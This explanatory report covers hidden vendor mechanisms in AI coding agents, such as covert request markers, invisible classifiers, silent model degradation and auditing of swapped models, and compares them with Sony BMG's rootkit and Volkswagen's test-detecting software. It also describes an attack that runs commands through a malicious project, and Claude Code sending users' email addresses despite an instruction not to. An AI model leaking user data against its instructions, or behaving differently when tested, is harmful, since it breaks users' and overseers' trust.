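# Hidden vendor software and disclosure norms for AI agents

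## What a hidden vendor mechanism is, and where one can sit in an AI agent

Software vendors have repeatedly shipped features that act on users without telling them, often for defensible reasons such as stopping copying or fraud, or keeping an ageing device running. In 2005, the record company Sony BMG hid copy-protection software on music CDs. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test, Uber's app treated suspected inspectors differently from other passengers, and Apple slowed iPhones with worn batteries. Similar features turned up in AI models and AI agents in 2025 and 2026. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model carries out tasks by itself, for example by reading files, running commands and editing code.

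A hidden mechanism is code or model behaviour that a vendor puts into a product and that affects users without their being told when it acts. The nearest standard term is "hidden functionality". MITRE's *CWE-912*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, uses it for functions that are not in any documentation or specification and that users cannot reach through an obvious interface. These include malicious code, joke games and hard-coded accounts that reduce maintenance costs. MITRE warns that even a harmless hidden function can give attackers more to exploit. A game buried in a spreadsheet program is hidden functionality but not a hidden mechanism, because it does not affect users who never find it. A restriction that a vendor describes once, deep in a technical report, counts as documented, but it is still a hidden mechanism because users are not told about it when they run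 into it.

A hidden mechanism differs from a bug in being intentional, but one incident can involve both. In November 2026 a user complained that Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, had sent their email address to outside websites. According to Anthropic's explanation, relayed by Cornelißen (2026) in *Claude Code schickte Mailadressen an Websites*, users had objected that the model invented names when it filled in the author line of a code comment, so the company added the account's email address to the text the model reads. The model then sometimes gave that address as a contact when it wrote its own web requests, because some websites ask automated visitors for one. Since August the same text had included an instruction not to send the address to outside services unasked, but the model did not reliably follow it. Anthropic intended to add the address but not to broadcast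 it. The company acknowledged the problem and began to ship fixes, though according to Claessens (2026), in *Claude Code a transmis les adresses mail de ses utilisateurs*, it had received warnings about its use of the data for several months.

In an outside attack, someone other than the vendor acts. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) described flaws in Claude Code that let an attacker run commands on a developer's machine and steal access keys once the developer opened a malicious project. That is worse than anything most vendors would build on purpose, but Anthropic wanted the flaws fixed and worked with the researchers. Reporting the problem to the vendor, the usual remedy, is much less useful when the vendor itself wrote the mechanism.

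Ordinary trade secrets also fall outside the definition. Claude Code's source code is proprietary, and when about 500,000 lines of it leaked in March 2026, Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) described plans for future features, such as an assistant that keeps working while the user is idle. A vendor may keep its designs secret, but secrecy becomes a problem when it covers what the product does to the person using it. The two can be separated even within a single feature. For example, a company can keep the workings of its fraud detector secret and still tell a customer that the detector has just blocked them.

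### One request, step by step

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives a full account of how the company's coding agent, Codex CLI, handles a request. In the article's example, a developer asks the agent to add a diagram to a project's README file.

An agent's work begins in the client, the part that runs on the user's own machine and sends requests to the vendor. Before Codex sends the developer's sentence anywhere, it adds standing instructions, a list of tools that the model may ask for, rules about which folders the agent may change, and a note of the current folder. A vendor could add anything else that a program on that machine can read, such as the time zone. Reading the program is a good way to find what the client adds. OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex. Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's, but the program is installed as compressed JavaScript,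 which a patient reader can follow. In *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, Thereallo (2026), an independent developer, read that JavaScript and found hidden markers that Claude Code wrote into some requests by changing the punctuation of a date. The same code listing, from around the end of June, shows the line that inserts the user's email address, so anyone could have found that line months before the November complaint.

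Findings from reading a client's code apply only to the version read. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) therefore advises developers in sensitive environments to record the version of each client and review updates before installing them. Reading the code can also bring legal trouble. Axios noted that Anthropic responded to earlier reverse engineering of Claude Code with a takedown notice.

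The system prompt is the instructions and context that the client or the vendor adds to a request before the model reads it. *Arbiter* (2026) counted 1,490 lines in Claude Code's system prompt, 298 in Codex's and 245 in Google's Gemini CLI's, all taken from published packages or source code. Small edits to this text change how an agent behaves. Zechner (2025), in *I was 40+ years old when Claude hacked itself*, recovered the prompts of successive Claude Code versions and found, for instance, that Anthropic had removed an instruction to delete leftover test files. Users would have noticed, at most, that the agent left more of these files behind.

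An agent's source code may not reveal the exact system prompt the model receives. Gemini CLI assembles its prompt from sections that can be switched on or off, so the code shows what Google could send, but not necessarily what a given user's copy sends. Part of the prompt may also never reach the user's machine. In OpenAI's system, Bolin explains, only the server writes the content of the highest-ranking message.

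The request is encrypted between client and vendor, but the user controls one end of the connection and can capture the full request there. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) did this for successive releases of five coding agents and sorted 1,886 requests into their parts. Capture exposes any files that leave the machine, as well as telemetry, the usage data a program reports to its vendor. Even someone who cannot decrypt the traffic can learn a lot from the size and timing of its packets. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites one method that identifies the agent behind a stretch of traffic with an F1 score of 0.866 (a combined measure of missed and mistaken identifications, where 1 is perfect) and another that identifies the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy. An upload of a whole project should stand out by its volume alone. Small additions are harder to notice; part of Claude Code's marker, for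 example, was a slightly different apostrophe, which a developer could have overlooked even with it on screen.

When the request reaches the vendor's computers, it may pass through classifiers, separate systems that sort requests, for example into permitted and suspect. The user can neither read these systems nor watch them run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work on frontier AI, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic's apps pass it to a different, usually weaker, model and tell the user which one. This is called fallback. Developers who reach Fable 5 through its programming interface (API) get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they have opted in to fallback. Users know about this because Anthropic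 chose to tell them. Without the message, the only sign of a fallback might be a somewhat worse answer.

A vendor could alter the model itself by swapping in a cheaper version, cutting the effort it spends, or steering it towards weaker work. Silent degradation means giving a deliberately worse answer without telling the user. Most users can look for it only by comparing answers, which is unreliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained programs to tell a model's text from that of a compressed, cheaper copy. The programs were right about half the time, no better than chance. Asking the models to identify themselves was also unreliable. They gave their family name and developer but were right about their size or compression less than 5% of the time, and a line in the system prompt could often make them claim to be another company's product. A dishonest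 provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, shows how much work a better test takes. Honest providers also vary their settings, so an odd batch of answers proves little. The auditor therefore runs the advertised model locally and works out how improbable each answer is under that model. The score of an answer is

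z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

where sₜ is the "surprisal" of the word or word fragment at position t (the negative logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the average surprisal to expect at that point, and σₜ² is its variance. The model's own answers should score near zero, while another model's answers can score much higher. The auditor adjusts one setting, the temperature, which governs how random the choice of words is, until the whole batch centres on zero. If more answers still score above 3 than honest settings would explain, the auditor flags the provider. With 200 requests, a tenth of which went to a substitute, the method caught the provider at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, and it wrongly flagged honest providers in at most 6.9% of audits. In one set-up it caught nothing.

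Even this test requires the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which users of closed models such as Claude do not have. It would also miss rare interventions. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated Fable 5's invisible limits on AI development work would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. A random sample of 200 requests would contain, on average, 0.06 affected requests, so an auditor would have to guess the topic before choosing what to test.

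The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the client runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times in one task. The developer can inspect the commands and the edited files, but can't read everything the model returns. Codex receives a summary of the model's reasoning together with an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can read but the user cannot. Bolin gives an ordinary reason for the encrypted block, which is that it lets customers who forbid OpenAI to store their data still benefit from the model's earlier reasoning. Even so, the user passes data back and forth without being able to check its contents.

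### Why agents raise the stakes

Coding agents have access to more than most programs a developer installs. Thereallo lists the file system, the command line, the version history and the browser. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) points out that agents' requests can contain private source code, credentials and unreleased features. The email incident shows that any text that reaches the model can leave again inside a command the model writes, and a developer who approves a routine web request may never look at its header.

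Agents also make varied mistakes, which makes deliberate faults hard to detect. Users would soon notice a calculator that returned a wrong sum, but a bug from a coding agent that its vendor has weakened looks like any other bug. Users struggle to prove even a broad, unintended decline. Claude Code worked worse for about a month in spring 2026. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and only later acknowledged engineering errors. If a fault that so many people noticed took weeks to establish, a deliberate and narrow one could last far longer.

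### Three degrees of openness

Most of the disputed AI mechanisms are either safeguards or anti-abuse features. Safeguards stop or limit uses that the vendor judges dangerous or forbidden. Anti-abuse features detect fraud, resale, copying and other breaches of the vendor's terms. Vendors' openness about these mechanisms has varied widely.

The most open option is notice at the point of use, meaning that the vendor tells the user as soon as a mechanism acts. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier works this way in Anthropic's apps. With the API, the notice goes to the developer's program, and the developer decides whether the customer sees it.

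A vendor can instead disclose the mechanism only in a document. Anthropic did this with the first version of Fable 5's limits on AI development work. It wrote in the model's system card (the report a lab publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards) that the limits would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The card runs to more than 300 pages, and a user who got worse code would probably not have thought to check it. Still, publication gave outsiders something to object to, and two days after the release Anthropic revised the card to describe a visible fallback.

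The vendor can also tell users nothing about the mechanism, as with the markers in Claude Code. Users then find out only if someone reverse-engineers the program, which outsiders can't do when the mechanism runs on the vendor's own servers.

### Distillation, and why labs want to stop it

Several of the AI mechanisms exist to prevent distillation, in which a lab collects a strong model's answers and trains a smaller model to reproduce them. Labs routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. They often forbid competitors from distilling those models, because a rival could quickly and cheaply acquire abilities that the original developer spent a great deal to build.

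Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them and redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic objects on public-interest as well as commercial grounds, arguing that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's protections against uses such as bioweapons development, and that copying undermines US export controls on advanced chips. The figures and the attribution come from Anthropic, which competes with the labs it names.

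A single distillation request may look harmless, but Anthropic explains that a campaign can be recognized by its pattern of tens of thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts, all aimed at one ability. Detection by pattern can wrongly flag legitimate users or requests as abusive, since a company that runs a large automated test could produce similar traffic. It also gives a lab a reason not to notify the accounts it flags, because a notice tells the distiller which ones to abandon. Anthropic's planned countermeasures include changes that would make the model's outputs less useful for distillation without harming legitimate customers. A customer who was wrongly flagged would have no way to know. Thereallo doubts that secrecy helps much, at least in the client, where a serious adversary can change a hostname or patch the program, and the people the marker still catches are mostly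 developers with unusual but legitimate set-ups.

### What to ask of each case

That dispute depends on facts that differ from case to case, starting with what the vendor hid and why. It also matters who found the mechanism and how, because a lucky discovery suggests that other mechanisms remain hidden, and whether the vendor denied the mechanism, defended it, apologised or removed it. The cases also differ in whether users kept trusting the vendor afterwards, whether regulators or courts stepped in, and whether there was defection, meaning that customers left for an alternative or banned the product.

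## Sony BMG's concealed copy protection, 2005 to 2007

In 2005 Sony BMG, a joint venture of Sony and Bertelsmann, was the world's second-largest record company. Its main product, the compact disc, was easy to copy because the music on it was not encrypted, and existing players could not have played encrypted discs. But the company could still add software to its discs, which Windows computers would run and stereos would ignore.

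Sony BMG licensed two such programs, XCP from the British company First 4 Internet and MediaMax from SunnComm, of Phoenix, Arizona. *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, by the Princeton computer scientists Halderman and Felten, who took both programs apart, gives the fullest technical account. It lists 52 titles (4.7 million discs) with XCP and 37 Sony titles (over 20 million discs) with MediaMax. Sony BMG sold only some of these discs, about 3 million with XCP and 14.1 million with MediaMax, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *Complaint* (2007). Press reports put XCP sales lower, at 2.1 million, perhaps because they counted shops' sales to the public while the FTC counted the label's sales to shops.

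### What the discs did to a computer

Both programs relied on autorun, a Windows feature that started whatever program a disc specified as soon as someone inserted the disc. An XCP disc opened an installer, which displayed a licence. While the listener read it, the installer checked the programs running on the computer against a list of nearly 200 copying tools. If it found one, it ejected the disc unless the listener closed the tool within 30 seconds. It also ejected the disc and quit if the listener declined the licence. If the listener accepted, it installed a music player and a set of drivers that sat between the CD drive and every other program. When a program such as iTunes tried to read the tracks, the drivers replaced the music with random noise. Sony BMG's own player could read the disc and burn up to three copies, which could not be copied further.

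Listeners could soon have defeated the copy protection if they were able to delete the drivers or edit the file that counted their remaining copies. First 4 Internet therefore added a rootkit, which is software that hides files and programs from a computer's owner. Malware authors write most rootkits. *Inside Sony's Rootkit* (Russinovich, 2005) explains how this one worked. Windows keeps a table with the addresses of its internal functions, including the ones that list files and running programs. XCP's driver replaced several of these addresses with those of its own functions. When another program requested a list, XCP got the real list from Windows, removed every item whose name began with "$sys$" and passed on the rest.

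The filter hid anything whose name began with "$sys$", no matter who had written it. In *Inside the Spyware Scandal* (MIT Technology Review, 2006), a researcher at the Finnish security company F-Secure demonstrated this to a reporter by renaming the Windows calculator "$sys$calc.exe" and restarting it. The calculator disappeared from the list of running programs.

XCP was also hard to recognise and remove, even for people who looked for it. Its background service was named "Plug and Play Device Manager", which sounds like part of Windows, and neither XCP nor MediaMax appeared in the Windows menu for removing programs. Anyone who found and deleted XCP's files could no longer use the CD drive, because Windows will not start a device if a driver registered to filter its traffic is missing.

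MediaMax had no rootkit, but it installed and started its blocking driver before it displayed the licence. Version 5 also copied almost twelve megabytes of player files before that point. If the listener declined the licence, the software ejected the disc but stayed on the computer. If the listener later inserted a version 5 disc again, the driver could become permanently active and start every time the computer did. Halderman and Felten say this permanent activation may have been a poorly tested upgrade routine, but they call the installation before consent a deliberate choice by SunnComm. The company had a commercial reason to make that choice, because each installed copy could block copying from any disc that carried MediaMax's mark, so a larger installed base made the product more attractive to other labels.

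Both players also reported what people listened to. When someone played a disc on a computer connected to the internet, the player sent a code for the album to a server, which could log the computer's IP address and the time. Sony ran the server for XCP discs, and SunnComm ran the one for MediaMax discs. The players used the connection to fetch artist pictures and advertisements.

### What listeners had agreed to

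Sony BMG told buyers in the XCP licence that it would install copy protection, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sony aims at pirates*, but it did not mention a rootkit. Russinovich (2005), in *Sony, Rootkits and Digital Rights Management Gone Too Far*, went back to the licence and found no warning that buyers would be unable to uninstall the software. Sony BMG also falsely stated in the licence that it collected no information about users or their computers (Mulligan and Perzanowski, 2007, *The Magnificence of the Disaster*). The licence capped the company's liability at five dollars and ended the buyer's rights if the disc was stolen or the buyer filed for bankruptcy.

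Buyers learned little more from the packaging. Discs had a "Content Protected" logo on the spine and a small grid of general information on the back. Halderman and Felten found that many of the discs they discuss mentioned protection software in tiny, confusing print but never explained that it might run or install as soon as the disc was inserted. An XCP buyer who clicked "Agree" had therefore consented, at most, to a program that limited copying. MediaMax installed even when the buyer declined it.

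### A hiding place for malware, and a worse repair

Less than two weeks after the rootkit became public, security companies found a malicious program that used it. The program arrived by spam email, took a name beginning with "$sys$" so that the rootkit would hide it, and let an attacker control the computer through a chat channel. World of Warcraft players used the same prefix to hide cheating tools from the game's detection software.

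Researchers disagree about how much danger the cloak added. Russinovich thought the press exaggerated it, since a virus could install its own rootkit. Halderman and Felten persuasively counter that installing a rootkit takes administrator privileges, but giving a file a particular name does not, so on a computer with XCP even a program without those privileges could hide from the administrator. In practice the damage seems to have been small. MIT Technology Review reported that the malicious program did not spread far, and Mulligan and Perzanowski partly credit antivirus companies that were already watching for it.

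Russinovich worried more about maintenance. Nearly all software has security flaws, and administrators deal with them by patching or removing the software. They cannot do either with a program they don't know is there. He found one such flaw in XCP's driver, which failed to check some of the data that other programs passed to it, so an ordinary program could crash Windows.

The first removal tool made computers less secure. To get it, a listener had to fill in a web form, wait days for an email, fill in a second form, install an ActiveX control, wait for another email and follow a link. An ActiveX control is a small program that web pages can operate once it is on a computer. XCP's control would download and run a file from any address it received, without checking where the file came from. It stayed on the computer afterwards, even if the listener gave up before finishing the removal, so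 any website the listener visited could use it to install any software. Matti Nikki, a Finnish computer science student, noticed the control's suspicious functions. Halderman and Felten then built a harmless demonstration attack and judged the tool a far greater risk than the rootkit.

SunnComm's tool for removing MediaMax had nearly the same flaw. MediaMax also had a separate hole that let any user of a computer replace its program files with malicious ones, and the first patch for that hole could set off the attack it was meant to prevent. An ordinary downloadable uninstaller would have avoided the ActiveX problem. Halderman and Felten conjecture that the vendors chose ActiveX because they wanted to be able to change or withdraw the tools later. If so, the desire to keep control over listeners' computers led to the security failure in the removal tools as well as the one in the original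 software.

### The finders, and their fear of the law

In the summer of 2005, John Guarino, who ran a two-man computer repair business in Manhattan, kept finding the same hidden files on customers' computers. Deleting them disabled the CD drive, so he usually reinstalled Windows. On 30 September he found the files on his own computer and connected them with an album by the singer Amerie that he had played the day before. He sent his logs to F-Secure, which confirmed that the files belonged to a rootkit and contacted Sony. Mulligan and Perzanowski date that contact to 4 October, but MIT Technology Review dates it to 17 October.

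F-Secure prepared a report but held it back until First 4 Internet could offer an uninstaller, as is customary when a researcher finds a flaw. Mark Russinovich discovered the program by chance while testing a rootkit detector he had co-written, which found hidden files on his own PC. He traced them to *Get Right with the Man*, a country album by the Van Zant brothers, and published a detailed account on his blog on 31 October without contacting the company. Discs with XCP had been on sale since April, and it took a specialist with a tool built for the purpose to expose the program.

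Other researchers had kept quiet because of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), which makes it unlawful to get around technology that protects copyrighted works. MIT Technology Review noted that the law had no exception for protection that itself does harm. A researcher who wanted to study XCP had to break through its cloak, and instructions for removing XCP also explained how to copy the disc. According to Mulligan and Perzanowski, other researchers had discovered problems with Sony BMG's software before Russinovich, but he was the first to reveal the rootkit publicly because of "the pall hanging over research in this field".

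The people best able to analyze hidden code were also the ones who most needed legal advice before they could disclose what they had found. Halderman and Felten, the Princeton researchers, thank a group of lawyers at two universities and remark that research of this type "does seem to require support from a team of lawyers". In December 2005 they wrote to the US Copyright Office about an exemption. Mulligan and Perzanowski, who advised them on the law, want Congress to create permanent exemptions for security research and for distributing tools that remove harmful protection software. The law does not explain every delay in disclosure. Guarino gave up because he saw no hope of stopping a large record company, and F-Secure waited out of professional courtesy.

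### From dismissal to recall

F-Secure's research director told MIT Technology Review that Sony BMG was at first angry that F-Secure had discussed the software with another Sony company. Sony BMG's managers then asked F-Secure to work with First 4 Internet, which planned to release a version without the rootkit in 2006 and leave the discs already sold unchanged. Thomas Hesse, the president of Sony BMG's digital business, later said the warning had looked like a routine matter.

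On 4 November, four days after Russinovich's post, Hesse told National Public Radio that most people "don't even know what a rootkit is" and asked why they should care. Around the same time the company released an update that removed the cloak but left the copy protection in place. Russinovich found that the update could crash a computer, because it unloaded the driver while Windows might still be using it.

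On 10 November Stewart Baker, an assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, reminded the entertainment industry that "it's not your computer". Sony BMG announced the next day that it would stop making XCP discs. On 14 November it expressed regret for the inconvenience and promised to exchange discs already sold, and within days it began recalling unsold discs from shops. By 18 November its lawyer had promised the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the company would test and disclose any future copy protection. Investigators for New York's attorney general still found XCP discs on sale later that month. MediaMax discs stayed on the market longer. Sony BMG stopped producing them in December but never formally recalled them.

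Halderman and Felten give two reasons why people were much angrier about Sony BMG's copy protection than about the security holes often found in other software. People don't expect a music CD to contain software, so buyers saw no reason to accept any risk from it. The vendors had also introduced many of the risks on purpose, and users were less forgiving of this than they might have been of a bug.

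### The lawsuits and the FTC's order

Texas sued in November 2005 under its anti-spyware law, and buyers filed suits in at least five states. The *Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* brought by Edwin Bonner and twelve other plaintiffs in New York also named First 4 Internet and SunnComm. Sony BMG reached a tentative settlement before the end of the year. Owners of XCP discs could get a clean replacement, $7.50 in cash and free downloads of that album and up to three others. The company denied any liability. In December 2006 the California Attorney General sought an injunction and financial penalties in a *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties and Other Equitable Relief* (2006). That month the company settled with more than 40 states for over $4 million, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Sony BMG Settles CD Rootkit Charges* (2007).

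The FTC announced its own settlement in January 2007 and made it final on 28 June. Sony BMG did not admit breaking the law. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2007) describes two kinds of charge. The first was that Sony BMG deceived buyers by selling the discs without adequately telling them about the software, the limits on copying and the reporting of what they played. The second was that it acted unfairly by installing, without proper notice and consent, software that exposed computers to attack, and by making that software hard to find and remove. An unfairness charge requires substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs, but it does not require a misleading statement. The agency reasoned that people could not avoid harm from software they did not know existed.

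The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2007) allowed Sony BMG to restrict copying, and mostly governed what the company had to tell people and when. The packaging of a protected CD had to explain that the disc would install software, how many copies it allowed and which kinds of device could receive the music. Sony BMG had to repeat this on the listener's screen before installing anything. The on-screen notice had to be "unavoidable", in understandable language, and large enough and displayed long enough for an ordinary person to read. Nothing elsewhere could contradict it. The listener then had to click a button clearly labelled as starting the installation. If people who refused the software would be unable to play the disc on a computer, Sony BMG had to disclose that on both the package and the screen.

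The order required Sony BMG to get separate consent before a disc could send information about listeners, their computers or their use of the music. The company had to explain this on screen, and the listener had to click to agree. Because Sony BMG could not add a notice to discs it had already made, it had to destroy data from those discs within three days and could not use it for marketing.

Whatever it disclosed, Sony BMG could not install copy protection that kept people from readily finding or removing it, for example by hiding files, giving them random or misleading names, or misrepresenting what they did. It also had to provide a working uninstaller and pay up to $150 for repairs to computers damaged by earlier attempts to remove XCP. The uninstaller could leave behind the record of how many copies a listener had made, provided that Sony BMG explained this before installation and the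 record did not affect the computer. Without that record, anyone could have reset the copy limit by uninstalling and reinstalling the software.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, had asked for stricter terms in the order, and the FTC (2007) explained in its reply why it refused most of them. The group wanted the notice kept separate from the licence. The FTC answered that the order already ruled out a disclosure below the first screen of a licence, because only that screen is unavoidable. It declined to require security testing because it had not charged Sony BMG with failing to test. It also rejected a broader disclosure about file formats, saying that details buyers don't care about would distract from the ones they do.

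The order requires notice on the package, before installation and before data leave the computer, but not when the software blocks a copy or turns the music into noise. This gap matters less for CDs because the limit is fixed at three copies, so a listener who has read the notice can work out what happened. That would be much harder with a mechanism that evaluates each user separately, such as a fraud detector. The order binds only Sony BMG and its successors, covers only CDs, and is due to expire on 28 June 2027.

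### Why a record company did this

The more charitable of the two explanations Mulligan and Perzanowski consider is that nobody at Sony BMG understood the software it had licensed. The company had reason to check, since one supplier, First 4 Internet, had specialised in filtering pornographic images and another, SunnComm, had started out providing Elvis impersonators. Outside security reviews of copy protection were common in the industry, and Sony, which owned half the company, had plenty of engineers. They argue that if the label did not know, it was because it cared too little about its customers' security to find out.

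Mulligan and Perzanowski find it more plausible that Sony BMG took a calculated risk. Copy protection on CDs can't stop file-sharing, because one unprotected copy is enough to supply the whole internet, and commercial pirates get past it easily. It can only limit copying among friends, which Hesse blamed for two-thirds of all piracy. The protection was therefore worth a little to the label, but it hurt buyers, who paid the usual price for a disc that did less. Sony BMG could have lowered the price, but Mulligan and Perzanowski conclude that it instead kept buyers from understanding what they were getting and from removing the protection afterwards. It probably also expected little protest, because studies had shown that people readily trade their privacy for small sums or convenience.

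The theory fits the full price, the vague packaging and the missing uninstaller. It doesn't explain as well why the other major labels, which faced the same market, settled for less invasive protection. Mulligan and Perzanowski point to Sony's habit of fighting its own customers, as when it demanded the removal of a hobbyist's software that taught its Aibo robot dog to dance, but this is weak evidence about a record label that Sony only half owned. F-Secure warned Sony BMG about the rootkit in October, about six months after the first discs went on sale. The company's slow response shows indifference at that point, but it doesn't prove that the company knew about the rootkit when it chose XCP.

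Halderman and Felten offer an explanation in which the label knew less. They argue that a start-up with few assets and no famous brand has little to lose, so it will take security risks that a large record company would refuse if it understood them. If the label doesn't understand the technology, the software will reflect the vendor's preferences. The companies disagreed about who was responsible. In July 2007 Sony BMG sued SunnComm's successor, the Amergence Group, claiming that MediaMax was defective. Amergence replied that Sony BMG had had the final say over what the software did.

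The evidence supports the view that Sony BMG took a calculated risk with the copying limits, which it knew about and did little to explain to buyers. The evidence that it took such a risk with the rootkit is much weaker. The company may have been careless in buying software from a reckless supplier, which would explain the known facts about equally well.

### Sales and the end of protected CDs

On 2 November 2005 the Van Zant album ranked 887th among music sales on Amazon. A day later, after customers had posted warnings in their reviews, it ranked 1,392nd, and by the Thanksgiving weekend it ranked 25,802nd. Sales in physical shops, where buyers saw no such reviews, hardly changed. Mulligan and Perzanowski take the contrast as a sign that informed customers stayed away. They may well be right, but the rankings cover only one album, and the recall was under way by Thanksgiving, so the largest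 fall partly reflects the disc being withdrawn from sale. The recall cost Sony BMG about $6.5 million in return fees and manufacturing.

Musicians began objecting to the copy protection before the rootkit became public, mainly because fans could not easily move the songs to iPods. The band My Morning Jacket published instructions for getting around MediaMax on its own album and sent more than a hundred home-burned copies to unhappy fans.

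By December 2006 no major label was releasing copy-protected CDs. The head of Macrovision, which had sold protection software to other labels, said the discovery had "spooked the industry", but EMI had also dropped the technology because it did not seem to be slowing piracy. In April 2007 EMI agreed to sell its whole digital catalogue through Apple without copy protection, and at the press conference Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, cited the rootkit as an example of failed CD protection. Mulligan and Perzanowski think the scandal helped bring about that change in the download market, though they do not regard it as the main cause.

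## Volkswagen and Uber: software that treated inspectors differently

Sony BMG's rootkit worked the same way on every Windows computer, so anyone with the right tool could find it by examining one machine. Volkswagen and Uber built software that behaved differently for inspectors. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleanly when the engine software recognised an official emissions test, and Uber's app showed a false map to people the company believed were city officials. An inspector who tried either product learned little about how it worked for everyone else.

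### How the engine software recognised a test

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that harm people's health. In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel for the United States, where much stricter NOx limits would apply in full from model year 2007. The project's supervisors concluded that they could not build an engine that met the limits and still attracted enough American buyers. The U.S. Department of Justice described how they responded in a statement of facts, which Volkswagen accepted as accurate when it agreed to plead guilty in January 2017.

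To win approval for a new model, a manufacturer tests it on a dynamometer, a machine with rollers that let the wheels turn while the car stays still. The test driver follows a published schedule of speeds, so results are comparable between cars, but the test is also easy to recognise. Volkswagen's software checked whether the car was following one of the standard schedules. If it was, the car ran in what the engineers called "dyno mode", with its pollution controls working properly, and passed. Otherwise it ran in "street mode", with the controls much reduced, and emitted up to about 40 times the NOx limit.

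Buyers would have noticed the drawbacks of cleaner exhaust. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, built a larger 3.0-litre engine that removed NOx by injecting AdBlue, a mixture of urea and water, into the exhaust. Its software injected less AdBlue on the road than in a test, so the cars could go longer between services and have a smaller AdBlue tank, which left more room in the boot. Drivers had no reason to complain, because they got these benefits while other people breathed the exhaust. Sony BMG's customers, by contrast, had noticed their computers misbehaving and taken them to John Guarino's repair shop.

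Around 2012, parts began to fail in some of the cars with the smaller 2.0-litre engine. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that these cars were staying in dyno mode on ordinary roads, which strained the exhaust system. They explained this to two supervisors, who told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it. The engineers then changed the software so that a car started in street mode and switched to dyno mode only when it recognised a test. To detect tests more accurately, they also added a check on the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns on a dynamometer. Volkswagen installed the new version during maintenance in cars already on the road and told customers that it would improve their cars.

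Some employees objected early on. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that the function, which Volkswagen had borrowed from Audi, was pure "cycle-beating" and unusable in that form. That autumn, engineers took their objections to a supervisor in charge of engine development, who let the project go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

US law already required manufacturers to describe and justify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every design element that sensed conditions such as speed or temperature and adjusted the pollution controls in response. Unless an exception applied, such as the one for protecting the engine from damage, the EPA classed any such element that weakened the controls in normal driving as a "defeat device" and would not approve the car. Volkswagen did not disclose the software in its applications for approval. The rule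 depended on the manufacturer's honesty unless someone tested the cars in a way the software would not recognize as a test.

### Three cars on real roads

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid West Virginia University to find out what diesel cars emitted in ordinary American driving. The project was small, with a proposed budget of $193,662 and an award of about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who worked on it.

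*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three cars, labelled A, B and C, fitted with portable emissions analysers. The team drove them over five routes in California, on motorways, in cities and up and down a mountain. Car A emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit, depending on the route, and car B emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Car C met the limit except on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the limit. The team also drove car B nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, and it averaged six times the limit.

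Cars A and B also took the standard dynamometer test at a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's pollution regulator. They emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre, well under the limit of about 0.043. Cold engines usually emit more than warm ones, but this could not explain the gap between the road and laboratory results, because the cars had started the road tests warm, while the laboratory test includes a cold start. The researchers had also checked all three cars for fault codes before choosing them and found none.

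Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested a technical reason for part of car A's excess emissions, which rose further whenever the car cleaned its soot filter, and warned that the results applied only to the three cars tested. Without reading any of the software, they had compared how the same car behaved in a setting its maker could predict and in one the maker could not, which revealed a gap but not its cause.

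### How regulators got an admission

CARB and the EPA spent more than a year asking Volkswagen for the cause. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes the company's strategy as disclosing as little as possible. Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical faults, and offered repairs that did not address the real cause. The regulators asked increasingly specific questions and tested cars themselves. They also had the power to keep new models off the market, and eventually threatened not to approve the 2016 models.

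Volkswagen's supervisors approved a script that would have kept the software secret at a meeting with CARB on 19 August 2015. An employee disobeyed and told the officials that some cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer than on the road. On 3 September a supervisor admitted that Volkswagen had installed a defeat device, but pretended not to have known about it before. In the meantime a company lawyer had hinted to engineers that they should delete documents before an order to preserve them took effect. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, though the company later recovered many of them.

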